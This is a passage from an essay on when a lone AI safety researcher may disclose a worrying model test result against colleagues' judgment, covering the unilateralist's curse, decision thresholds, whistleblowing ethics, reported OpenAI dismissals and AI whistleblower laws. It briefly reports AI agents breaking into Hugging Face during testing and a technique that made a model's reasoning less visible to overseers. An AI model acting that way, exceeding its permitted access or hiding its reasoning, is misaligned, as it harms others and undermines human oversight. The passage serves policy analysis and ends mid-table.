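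One reply is that he should have imagined a larger electorate. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, mention the American public and opponents of the war elsewhere, who might have favoured disclosure but had no documents to leak. Outsiders can't judge secret material they haven't read, so they suggest imagining what outsiders would decide if they knew its contents. This is a reasonable way to include the people a decision affects, but it is easy to abuse, because someone who wants to leak a document can usually imagine a public that approves.

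Ellsberg's case may also fall outside the model. A commenter on Hornbein's *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (2020) argued that many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. If so, they opposed a leak partly to protect themselves, and their opposition was weaker evidence that it would do harm. Others may have kept quiet because they feared prison, even if they thought the papers should come out. Ellsberg could have given little weight to either group's inaction and still followed the principle. Most of the nine researchers' colleagues, by contrast, have said what they think and are trying to prevent the same harm as the nine are.

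### Has acting alone mostly done good?

Besides Ellsberg, Hornbein's examples of celebrated dissenters include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to disinfect their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Hornbein concludes that in most areas the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh the harms. Bostrom and colleagues themselves accept that following the principle throughout history might not have made the world better. Their 2013 draft considers the possibility that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

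Some of these examples have little to do with the curse. Tubman did not share a goal with her opponents, who wanted to preserve slavery. Semmelweis is a better test, since he and the doctors who rejected his advice presumably all wanted patients to live.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes and forget the failures. Suppose that out of 100 unilateral acts, 30 did good and 70 did harm, and that people remember 18 of the good ones and 7 of the harmful ones. Then 72% of the acts they remember did good, although most of the 100 did harm. These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't count real cases. Forgetting could also bias the record in the other direction, because few people hear about a warning that somebody decided not to give.

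Their other main reply is that the curse may have done some good by offsetting a bias against acting. If scholars in earlier centuries were far too deferential to authority, the curse would have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Hornbein thinks the pressures against acting are still strong, and lists instinctive conformity, loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* similarly suggests that people may already conform enough to correct for the curse without knowing it, in which case deliberately trying to conform would go too far.

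Whether people should be more cautious depends on how much existing pressure already restrains them. In the team's figures, the best rule without communication was for each person who favoured disclosure to send the file 23% of the time. If fear of dismissal kept that rate down to 10%, the nine would make 24% of the harmful disclosures but only 48% of the good ones. They would get the right outcome 62% of the time instead of 66%, so they would do slightly better if they were bolder. If half of those who favoured disclosure sent the file, they would be well above the best rate and should be more cautious.

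Nobody has measured whether AI safety researchers act alone too often, and the answer probably varies with the kind of act. Someone who leaks a company's documents can lose a job and a large shareholding, as the experiences of OpenAI's former employees suggest, so justified leaks may be too rare. Bostrom and colleagues point out that science now rewards originality and being first, so scientists may have little bias left against acting alone. This applies more to publishing findings than to leaking documents.

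In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. An entrepreneur can likewise pursue an idea that most people think worthless, because society benefits when many people try, even if most fail. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three.

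How strongly Armstrong's argument applies to the team's file depends on what could go wrong. If a fault in the test produced the result, the evaluator would probably find the fault, much as a drug trial would catch a side effect. But no later check could undo the harm if details in the file reached an attacker, or restore the evaluator's access if the company cut it back. The researcher therefore has more reason to be cautious about those two dangers than about a false alarm.

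A general bias against acting also doesn't give the researcher a reason to ignore the eight colleagues. If people are afraid to send files, the fact that nobody else has sent this one is weak evidence about what they think. But the eight have said that disclosure would do harm, and their opinions count for as much as before unless fear has also changed what they say.

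## How sure must a researcher be before acting?

How confident the researcher must be before sending the file depends on how much good sending it would do if they are right and how much harm if they are wrong. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may have a disease and the treatment is risky. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out the classic formula for the lowest probability of disease that justifies treatment, which they credit to Pauker and Kassirer. The same formula works for the team of nine.

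### A threshold for acting

Let G be the gain if the researcher is right, meaning how much better things would turn out if they sent the file than if they kept it inside the company. Let L be the loss if they are wrong, again compared with keeping the file. For a credence of p, the expected value of sending it, which is the average result over many such situations, is:

p × G − (1 − p) × L

Keeping the file has an expected value of zero, because G and L already measure the difference from that choice. Sending it is therefore better when:

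p > L/(G + L)

If the gain from acting on a correct judgment equals the loss from acting on a wrong one, the researcher must be more than 50% confident before acting. The threshold rises to 75% if the loss is three times the gain, and falls to 10% if the gain is nine times the loss.

The formula also gives how large the gain must be for a given credence. A researcher who thinks the eight colleagues judged independently has a credence of 0.26%, so a justified disclosure would have to do 377 times as much good as a mistaken one would do harm. With a 10% chance that the eight are repeating one source, the credence is 36.5%, and 1.7 times as much good as harm is enough. With a 1% chance, the figure is about 9. Two researchers who agree about the stakes could therefore reach opposite decisions because only one suspects a shared source.

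These credences already include the colleagues' opposition, so the researcher shouldn't also raise the threshold because eight people object.

The researcher can easily overstate the gain. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the benefit of treating it. The researcher could make a related mistake by combining their credence that disclosure would do more good than harm with the gain from preventing the worst catastrophe they can imagine. Disclosure might do only a little good in most of the cases where it helps. Suppose the gain equals L in nine out of ten of those cases and is 20 times L in the tenth. The average gain is then 2.9 times L, which gives a threshold of 26%, whereas using only the largest gain would give 5%.

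Patients can also give the harms of treatment extra weight in the medical formula. If the benefit and harm are equal but the patient minds the harm twice as much, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. The patient is choosing risks for their own body, but the researcher is choosing mainly for other people, so the researcher's personal taste for risk is a poor guide to how much weight the harm should get.

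### If the danger would come to light anyway

The company's own staff may rerun the test, or an evaluator may find the problem in its next review. If that happens in time, sending the file adds nothing, but a mistaken disclosure would still do just as much harm. If there is a 50% chance that the danger would come to light anyway, the researcher should count only half of G. For equal stakes, this raises the threshold from 50% to 67%. At a credence of 36.5%, the gain must be about 3.5 times the loss instead of 1.7.

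If a colleague would otherwise send the same file, the researcher's restraint would prevent neither the good nor the harm. G and L therefore shrink together, and the threshold stays the same.

### Waiting for evidence

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) considered a doctor who can order a further test, and found two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and test first only in between.

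Suppose G is twice L, so that without further evidence the threshold is 33%. The researcher can ask an equally reliable and fully independent person to examine the result. A favourable opinion would multiply the odds by 7/3, and an unfavourable one by 3/7. If the researcher's credence is below 18%, even a favourable opinion won't lift it above 33%. If it is above 54%, even an unfavourable one won't bring it below 33%. Between 18% and 54%, the opinion could change the decision, so the researcher should ask first if asking has no downside.

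A credence of 36.5% is in that range. Sending the file immediately would have an expected value of about 0.10 × L. Asking first, and sending the file only if the other person agrees, would raise that to about 0.32 × L, because it prevents 70% of the mistaken disclosures and loses only 30% of the good ones. Asking first is still better unless the delay would destroy more than 44% of the gain. If the credence were 0.26%, a favourable second opinion would raise it only to 0.62%, so the researcher would need much stronger evidence.

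### Acts that nobody can undo

Waiting has this advantage because nobody can recall the file once it has been sent. If the researcher could withdraw it without lasting effect, they could send it at once and take it back if the opinion was unfavourable.

Some harms are partly reversible. If the evaluator could repair 80% of the damage from a mistaken disclosure, for example by correcting a false alarm, the researcher should count only a fifth of L. For equal stakes, the threshold then falls from 50% to 17%. The harm from staying silent can be irreversible. If the company is about to let anyone download the model, evidence that arrives a month later may be useless because nobody will be able to collect all the copies.

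| Stakes | Basic threshold | If there is a 50% chance that the danger would come to light anyway | If 80% of the harm is repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is three times the gain | 75% | 86% | 38% |
| The gain and loss are equal | 50% | 67% | 17% |
| The gain is twice the loss | 33% | 50% | 9% |
| The gain is nine times the loss | 10% | 18% | 2% |

### Moral caution

Some philosophers think people shouldn't take such gambles when they have a safe alternative. Matheson (2016), in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, proposes that people should refrain from an act if they know that refraining wouldn't be wrong and have good reason either to believe that the act is seriously wrong or to suspend judgment about whether it is.

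In *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* (2021), Matheson gives the example of Vlad, who is crushing cars at a junkyard. His friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into the next car, while another friend, Marco, is quite sure she hasn't. Vlad must not crush the car until he has checked. Crushing it without looking would be wrong even if it turned out to be empty, and nobody could object to leaving it alone.

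Disagreement among well-informed people can put someone in Vlad's position. If they disagree about whether an act is seriously wrong, one should suspend judgment, and if they all agree that refraining is permissible, one should refrain. Moral caution doesn't forbid every avoidable risk. Matheson would not apply it to an act that was 89% likely to be permissible, even if an alternative was 93% likely to be. But the researcher's credence that disclosure would do more good than harm is far below 89%, whether it is 0.26% or 36.5%. Unlike the threshold formula, moral caution could therefore lead to the same decision in both cases.

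The principle applies only if nobody seriously disputes the alternative. Matheson's own example of a case where it gives no guidance is cancer research on animals. Some experts think the research is seriously wrong, and others think it would be seriously wrong to give up the chance of saving human lives. An AI safety researcher who has found signs of a serious danger may be in the same situation, because keeping quiet could also be a serious wrong.

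One person's objection may not be enough to put the permissibility of silence in dispute. Matheson imagines ten people separately working out their shares of a restaurant bill. Nine get $37 and one gets $39, and he thinks it reasonable to conclude that the one made a mistake. By that standard, if all eight colleagues think silence is permissible, the researcher's lone objection is weak evidence that it isn't. But if the eight colleagues are repeating one source, the split is closer to one against one, and both options are in dispute.

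The team may also have an option that nobody disputes, such as asking the company for permission to show the evaluator the result. Moral caution would favour trying that first. If the company refuses, the researcher still has to choose between two disputed options.

Matheson thinks caution can be right even when it does some harm. In another of his cases, a crate marked "living organisms" arrives at a bonfire. It contains diseased cacti that should be burned as soon as possible, but it might have contained a child. He argues that it would have been wrong to burn the crate unopened, even if the disease spread in the meantime. The researcher's case differs because opening a crate takes only a moment and shows what is inside, while the researcher may have no way of answering their question before the model's release.

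A common objection is that moral caution would block moral progress. If the experts in some society were divided over whether interracial marriage was seriously wrong, and everyone agreed that people may stay single, the principle would forbid such marriages. Matheson considers accepting this as an unfortunate result of living among confused people. He also considers a weaker principle, which doesn't apply when refraining would require a significant moral sacrifice from the person who refrains. This version would help a couple who want to marry, but it would help the researcher less, because the researcher's silence would mostly harm other people.

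He also exempts from the principle people who have a justified explanation of why the majority is mistaken, and perhaps those with good reason to think that moral progress depends on them. Most determined dissenters will believe they qualify. An explanation such as "They are protecting their shares" therefore needs evidence from outside the dispute, as it did when the researcher was deciding whom to count as a peer.

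### When the stakes are enormous

Many AI safety researchers worry about human extinction, and stakes that large bring the threshold close to zero. Suppose a mistaken disclosure would cause 1,000 deaths and a justified one would save all 8 billion people alive. The threshold is then about one in 8 million, so the researcher should send the file at a credence of 0.26%, or even at one ten thousand times lower.

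The gain, G, is only the difference that disclosure would make, so it is a mistake to count the whole catastrophe. If a justified disclosure would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and the threshold would be 11%.

Correcting the estimate doesn't remove the underlying problem, because a large enough harm can outweigh any small probability. In Balfour's fictional dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint of beer. The stranger says the brewery also develops vaccines, and the price of one more pint will keep its factory running long enough to save humanity from a plague. Pascal thinks this has a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so buying the pint would save ten lives on average, and he buys it. The stranger then points out that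 every act has some tiny chance of causing or preventing extinction. Pascal might even have to commit murder if the calculation favored it.

Pascal objects that he can invent equally plausible stories on the other side. On the way to one shop, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Going to the other would support a business whose bright orange packaging might one day put a political leader in a rash mood. The stranger replies that the two risks needn't be exactly equal, and the slightest difference would determine what Pascal must do.

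The nine researchers could argue in the same way. The dissenter imagines that the evaluator might prevent an extinction, and a colleague imagines that the file might help an attacker cause one. The dissenter should send the file if the probabilities are two in a million and one in a million, but not if they are reversed, and nobody can estimate them well enough to tell. The colleague could also use this reasoning to justify deleting the file or ruining the dissenter's reputation. Someone convinced that faster AI development would save millions of lives could use it to justify hiding the test result.

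Some philosophers nevertheless defend the calculation. Fanaticism here means the view that a tiny probability of a large enough gain is better than any moderate gain that is certain. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting this view has worse consequences than accepting it. One difficulty with rejecting it is that a series of small steps can lead to it. Most people would choose a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives over saving 1,000 for certain. They would probably also accept another small reduction in the chance of success for ten times as many lives, and then another. After 1,000 such steps, the chance of success is about 0.004%. Anyone who thinks each step is an improvement, and that a series of improvements must end with something better, has to prefer that chance to saving the 1,000 for certain.

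Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory faces at least one of three difficulties. On some theories, people should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. On others, they may pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On the rest, a series of improvements need not end with something better than the starting point. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, still thinks people should choose moderate gains that are certain over actions that almost certainly won't work. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes an intermediate view: people can rationally hold a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but not the most comprehensive forms of either pursuing or rejecting long shots.

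The researcher can decide about the file without settling that debate. The online reference entry *Pascal's mugging* points out that people sometimes use this label for any argument with high stakes, even if the probability isn't small. A credence of 36.5% is far too high for the label to fit. Even 0.26% is about 1 in 380, and people routinely insure themselves against less likely events. If the researcher had good evidence that the gain was more than 377 times the loss, a credence of 0.26% would be a serious reason to act. An argument from high stakes becomes unreliable when the probability is so small that no evidence could show whether it is larger than the probability of the opposite disaster.

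### Rules, promises and rights

Someone who cares only about consequences may still do better by following rules than by calculating the consequences each time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argues that evolution may have led people to believe sincerely that they are acting for others when their actions mainly benefit themselves. According to a later summary of the essay, this may give people consequentialist reasons to avoid explicitly consequentialist reasoning.

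In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky applies a similar argument to the rule against deceiving oneself. Someone who thinks of a brilliant reason to break it is more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception. This can happen with any good rule, as some invented figures show. Suppose breaking the rule would do good on 10 occasions out of 1,000. People recognise nine of these, but they also see an exception on 99 of the other 990. When they think they have found an exception, they are right only 9 times out of 108, or about 8%. Breaking the rule on those occasions would be worthwhile only if the gain from a real exception were more than 11 times the loss from a mistaken one.

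Yudkowsky treats some rules as stricter than others. In 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry with civilians aboard to stop a shipment for the Nazi atomic programme. Yudkowsky writes that he can't say a word against the sinking, although he thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built the bomb anyway.

A promise of confidentiality is a reason to keep the file inside the company even if sending it would do good. One way to include the promise in the calculation is as a cost K, which the researcher incurs by breaking it whether or not the disclosure helps. The threshold becomes:

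p > (L + K)/(G + L)

If G is twice L and K is half of L, the threshold rises from 33% to 50%. At a credence of 36.5%, the gain would have to be about 3.1 times the loss instead of 1.7 times. If K is as large as G, no credence is high enough to justify breaking the promise.

This may still misrepresent what a promise is for. A promise lets people rely on someone without having to guess what that person will later calculate. If researchers broke their promises whenever doing so had a slightly positive expected value, colleagues would show them less and companies would share less with evaluators. But the people whom a dangerous model could hurt never agreed to the secrecy, so a promise between a company and its employee is a weak reason for leaving them exposed to a serious danger. Someone who foresees this conflict can refuse to make the promise, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI.

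Rights also limit what one person may do to another for the sake of a better total. If the file contains users' private conversations, their claim to privacy isn't merely another item in L that benefits to strangers can outweigh. The researcher can often respect that claim by removing the conversations. Rights can also favour disclosure, since people endangered by a model may have a right to know.

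Such limits are most useful where the calculations are least reliable. A rule against destroying evidence or forging test results protects each side from the other when colleagues are sure that disclosure would be a disaster and the dissenter is equally sure that silence would be. An absolute rule is hard to defend when a danger is both grave and nearly certain, but a researcher with a credence of 0.26% or 36.5% is far from nearly certain.

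### Pay, belonging and recognition

Personal motives can influence both sides. Colleagues who stay silent keep their salaries, shares and friends at work. The dissenter may gain recognition and admiration outside the company, and may enjoy feeling morally superior to colleagues. People on either side can sincerely mistake what benefits them for what is right.

The dissenter's own judgment is also weaker evidence if they have a motive to disclose, such as the prospect of recognition. Suppose this motive biases the dissenter towards disclosure as strongly as owning shares biased a colleague against it. If there is a 10% chance that the eight colleagues share a source, the dissenter's credence should fall from 36.5% to 27%, and the gain needed to justify disclosure rises from 1.7 to 2.7 times the loss.

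If fear of losing their job instead biases the dissenter just as strongly towards silence, and they favour disclosure anyway, their credence should be about 50%, and a gain roughly equal to the loss is enough to justify disclosure. A dissenter with a lot to lose therefore has somewhat more reason to trust their own conclusion. But a large sacrifice is good evidence that they are sincere and much weaker evidence that they are right, since someone who gives up a salary may value recognition more, or may already have wanted to leave.

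Motives can also distort the estimates of G and L. If the gain and loss are really equal, the threshold is 50%. A dissenter who doubles the gain and halves the loss will calculate a threshold of 20%, while a colleague who does the reverse will calculate 80%. With a credence of 36.5%, the dissenter would send the file, even though their credence is below the correct threshold.

As a precaution, the dissenter can write down the credence, the gain and the loss before considering how the decision would affect their own career, then show the figures to someone who has nothing to gain either way. They can also ask themselves whether they would still send the file if nobody would ever learn who sent it. Colleagues who object can ask themselves whether they would still do so if their jobs and shares were safe.

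## When is it justified to report or leak what a company keeps secret?

The dissenter on the team of nine has so far considered giving the test result only to an outside evaluator. The dissenter could also give it to the company's board, a government official or a newspaper, and each would do something different with it. Philosophers disagree about when an employee may share such information outside the company.

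### Three accounts of whistleblowing

Richard De George's textbook *Business Ethics* gives the classic conditions. An employee may go public if the company's product or policy will seriously harm the public, they have told their immediate superior, and, if that achieved nothing, they have tried the company's other channels, usually up to the board. Going public becomes a duty if the employee also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, with a chance of success that is worth the personal risk.

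Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this fits few real whistleblowers, who often speak after the harm has happened and seldom prevent it. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and testified about it after the shuttle exploded, too late to prevent the harm. Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. He argues that people must reveal what they know if they learned it through their own voluntary work for a legitimate organisation, the organisation is doing serious moral wrong, and their work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak out. They must be justified in believing this, and it must be true.

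In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Candice Delmas calls the unauthorized disclosure of state secrets political vigilantism, because the whistleblower challenges how the state uses power by overstepping the limits it has set around its secrets. She thinks it can still be justified if it reveals something the public ought to know and deliberate about, and if the whistleblower limits the harm. Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is an obvious candidate for a justified disclosure.

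Peer disagreement matters most for De George's condition that the evidence would convince a reasonable observer. If eight colleagues have read the file and see no danger in it, the file would probably not convince such an observer either, unless the colleagues are biased, for example by owning shares in the company. Without convincing evidence, the dissenter might be permitted to speak but would have no duty to. If six of the eight accept the danger and object only to the disclosure, the evidence condition is easier to meet. The dispute is then about whether disclosure would bring about any useful change.

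### A danger that breaks no law

De George's first condition can apply to a harm that has not happened yet. But he wrote of products that will do serious harm, and a test result usually supports only a probability of harm. The researcher therefore has to weigh how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, as with the threshold for acting.

A researcher can document what the model did in the test, who was told and what the company decided, but not a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Requiring enough evidence to justify an investigation is reasonable, but requiring proof of the danger would rule out nearly every early warning.

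Trying internal channels first also makes sense because colleagues may find a mistake before the file leaves the company. All six named whistleblowers whose cases AIWI collected had done so. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month seeking answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned and spoke publicly. A researcher can't wait a month if the company plans to release the model next week.

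Managers may also reject a warning for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress discussed two OpenAI employees who had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They gave this warning months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives reportedly answered that quick testing was necessary to keep the releases on schedule. An employee shouldn't have to exhaust channels that are too slow or lead back to the people who made the disputed decision.

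A good chance of success is the hardest of De George's conditions to meet. A regulator can often stop a company that is breaking the law, but if no law forbids the company's release, the regulator may agree with the researcher and still be unable to act.

Davis's account fits an honest disagreement about risk less well, because colleagues who sincerely think a model is safe enough are not obviously doing anything wrong, even if they are mistaken. It fits better when the company has announced that the model passed its tests and the file shows that it failed. The researcher then has to compare a public statement with a document, which is much easier than predicting a catastrophe. A researcher who ran the test also has a stronger duty than one who only heard about it, since the company is using the tester's work to reassure the public.

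Delmas's account doesn't require a leak to expose lawbreaking, because the public may want to deliberate about whether the law should change. Delmas wrote it for states, and there is less reason to respect a company's secrets, since no elected government decided on them. But some company secrets also protect the public. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and might help attackers reproduce dangerous capabilities. The public's interest in deliberating is a reason to reveal that a danger exists and how the company handled it, but rarely a reason to publish instructions for causing the harm.

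### Letting someone else judge the facts

Someone who leaks a file to force a company to delay a release is relying on their own judgment that the danger is real. If they give the file to a competent body instead, it can check that judgment before anyone acts on it.

Suppose that delaying the release would gain G if the danger is real and lose L if it is a false alarm. A successful leak forces the delay in both cases, so with equal stakes the researcher must be more than 50% sure that the danger is real. Now suppose the researcher reports to a body that orders a delay with probability a if the danger is real and b if it is a false alarm. For a credence of d that the danger is real, reporting does more good than harm on average when:

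d > bL/(aG + bL)

If the body acts on 90% of real dangers and 10% of false alarms, a credence of just over 10% that the danger is real is enough. The team's original claim, that showing the file to the evaluator would do more good than harm, already takes the evaluator's judgment into account, so the researcher shouldn't lower the threshold for that claim as well.

The second check also reduces the unilateralist's curse. If each of the nine leaks the file whenever they independently judge the danger to be real, a false alarm causes a delay 96% of the time, the same rate as for harmful disclosures earlier. If they report it to this body instead, a false alarm causes a delay just under 10% of the time, and the body still acts on nearly 90% of the real dangers. The nine would do about as well as if they had followed a majority vote, at least until the body received so many false alarms that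 it stopped examining reports carefully.

The case for reporting depends on giving the recipient evidence to check. If the researcher reports only that the model is dangerous, the recipient must either trust the claim or ignore it. Transcripts, the test's settings and the other eight researchers' objections would let an evaluator find any fault in the test. If the researcher sends only the most alarming transcripts, the evaluator will probably repeat any mistake the researcher made, and the evaluator's agreement will be little evidence that the model is dangerous.

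### If the recipient is weak, biased or careless

The table uses invented figures for several recipients, with equal stakes. The last column shows the average result of disclosure if there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, on a scale where 1 is the gain from a justified delay.

| Recipient | Acts on real dangers | Acts on false alarms | Credence needed | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
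| The public, through a leak that forces a delay | 100% | 100% | 50% | −0.40 |
| A competent and impartial body | 90% | 10% | 10% | +0.20 |
| The same body, shown one-sided extracts | 90% | 50% | 36% | −0.08 |
| A weak body, or one that favours the company | 30% | 3% | 9% | +0.07 |
| A body eager to find fault | 95% | 65% | 41% | −0.17 |
| A competent body with a 20% chance of letting the file become public | 92% | 28% | 23% | +0.08 |

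A researcher needs little confidence to report to a weak body because it seldom does anything, right or wrong. But the benefit of reporting to it is also small, and the harm from reporting can easily outweigh it. If the company would respond to any report by cutting outside evaluators' access, a harm of 0.1, a report to the competent body would still have a net benefit of 0.10, while a report to the weak one would do slightly more harm than good.

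A body that favours the company might reveal the researcher's identity to management. One that is eager to find fault with the company is nearly as risky as a leak, even if it has official powers and keeps the file confidential. It may appeal most to the researcher because it is the most likely to agree with them, but how it treated earlier reports that turned out to be mistaken is a better guide to its value.

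The last row assumes that a file that gets out forces a delay, just as a leak would. It doesn't count the harm from details that help an attacker, which can occur even if the researcher is right about the danger. The researcher can reduce this risk by removing those details or by showing the evidence without handing over a copy.

The case for going to the press is strongest when no official body is both competent and able to act. AIWI describes an internal Meta document, approved by the company's legal team, that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. After journalists published its contents, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. AIWI also credits Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, with shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act.

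Readers could judge Meta's policy for themselves because it stated what the company allowed and took no expertise to interpret. The case for leaking the team's test result is weaker, because the test might be faulty, most readers couldn't tell if it was, and the file might help an attacker. A researcher therefore needs less confidence to give the press a document that is easy to understand and safe to publish than to leak technical evidence, even though neither disclosure can be undone.

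### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026 say their contact with outsiders was part of their jobs. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

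OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. In its first statement, it said the three fired safety team members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. ABC News reported that the company also denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

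In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues replied that they had followed the working norms of the time. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning and check it for signs of misbehaviour. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, understood that senior staff supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

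Wang's dispute was about an executive's email, which OpenAI had let her read for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies, but the three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was without precedent and that the company was still developing its policies during the work. Both could be partly right, since a clear general rule about confidential information can leave an employee unsure what to tell an auditor the company has invited. Without details of the alleged violations, outsiders can't determine whether any of the three broke a rule. OpenAI may be withholding those details to protect confidential material, or because they would not persuade anyone.

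On 1 September, before OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, the technology news site *The Information* published an article based on a leak about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The technique reportedly made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI then searched for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. The company's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages.

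The three deny leaking to *The Information*, and Constantin reports that they also deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. The disappearing messages are weak evidence of guilt or innocence, because people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide misconduct. Using them also erased a record that might have cleared the three.

Korbak and colleagues added that they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their own work on proposed limits across companies on developing AI designs that nobody can monitor. They didn't explain in their letter how it did so. One plausible explanation is that companies negotiating such limits must tell each other something about their designs, and will share less if they expect to read it in the press.

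People accused of leaking have an obvious motive to say that a leak hurt them, so readers should treat their claim with some caution. If it is correct, the leaker may have damaged an effort they would have supported, possibly without knowing it existed. Three other people came under suspicion after the leak. A researcher who thinks a leak is the only way to get a problem addressed should first find out, as far as possible, whether colleagues are already working on it.

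On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The dissenter on the team of nine knows they don't have permission to send the file, so they would have a weaker defence than any of these four.

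### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a law. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report violations to a government agency or inside their company. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests showed that the model could, with a little manipulation, help someone make biological weapons. If the release broke no law or regulation, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who warned the government.

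Contracts and trade secret law add to the risk. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a legitimate whistleblower, but an employee can't count on that. Since 2016, a federal law has given people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, provided their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This doesn't help someone warning about a danger that breaks no law.

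California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, even if those activities break no other law. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself, for example by making a materially false statement about such a risk.

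SB 53 also limits who can report and which dangers count. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of protected workers and weakened other safeguards. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The nine researchers would probably qualify, but an engineer on another team who came across the same file might not. The catastrophe must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI criticised an early version of the bill for omitting models that give terrorists expert help with conventional explosives, and the final list omits them too.

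Under the AI Act's original timetable, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive applies to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur as well as those that have happened. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A researcher in Europe may therefore be able to report a future danger as a present breach if the company has failed to assess or address it properly.

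The directive makes it easier to go to an authority than to the public. People can report to the company or directly to a competent authority. They are protected if they go public after reporting to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They can also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem, for example because it is colluding with the company. Much like the argument about recipients, these rules require a further reason before someone bypasses a body that could check the facts.

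The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect private-sector employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this standard suits uncertain AI risks better than SB 53's threshold of mass casualties. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. Both were still proposals when the paper was written in August.

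| Law | Can it cover a danger that breaks no other law? | Protected recipients | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | No | Government agencies and people with authority inside the company | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | The state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can investigate | In force since January 2026 |
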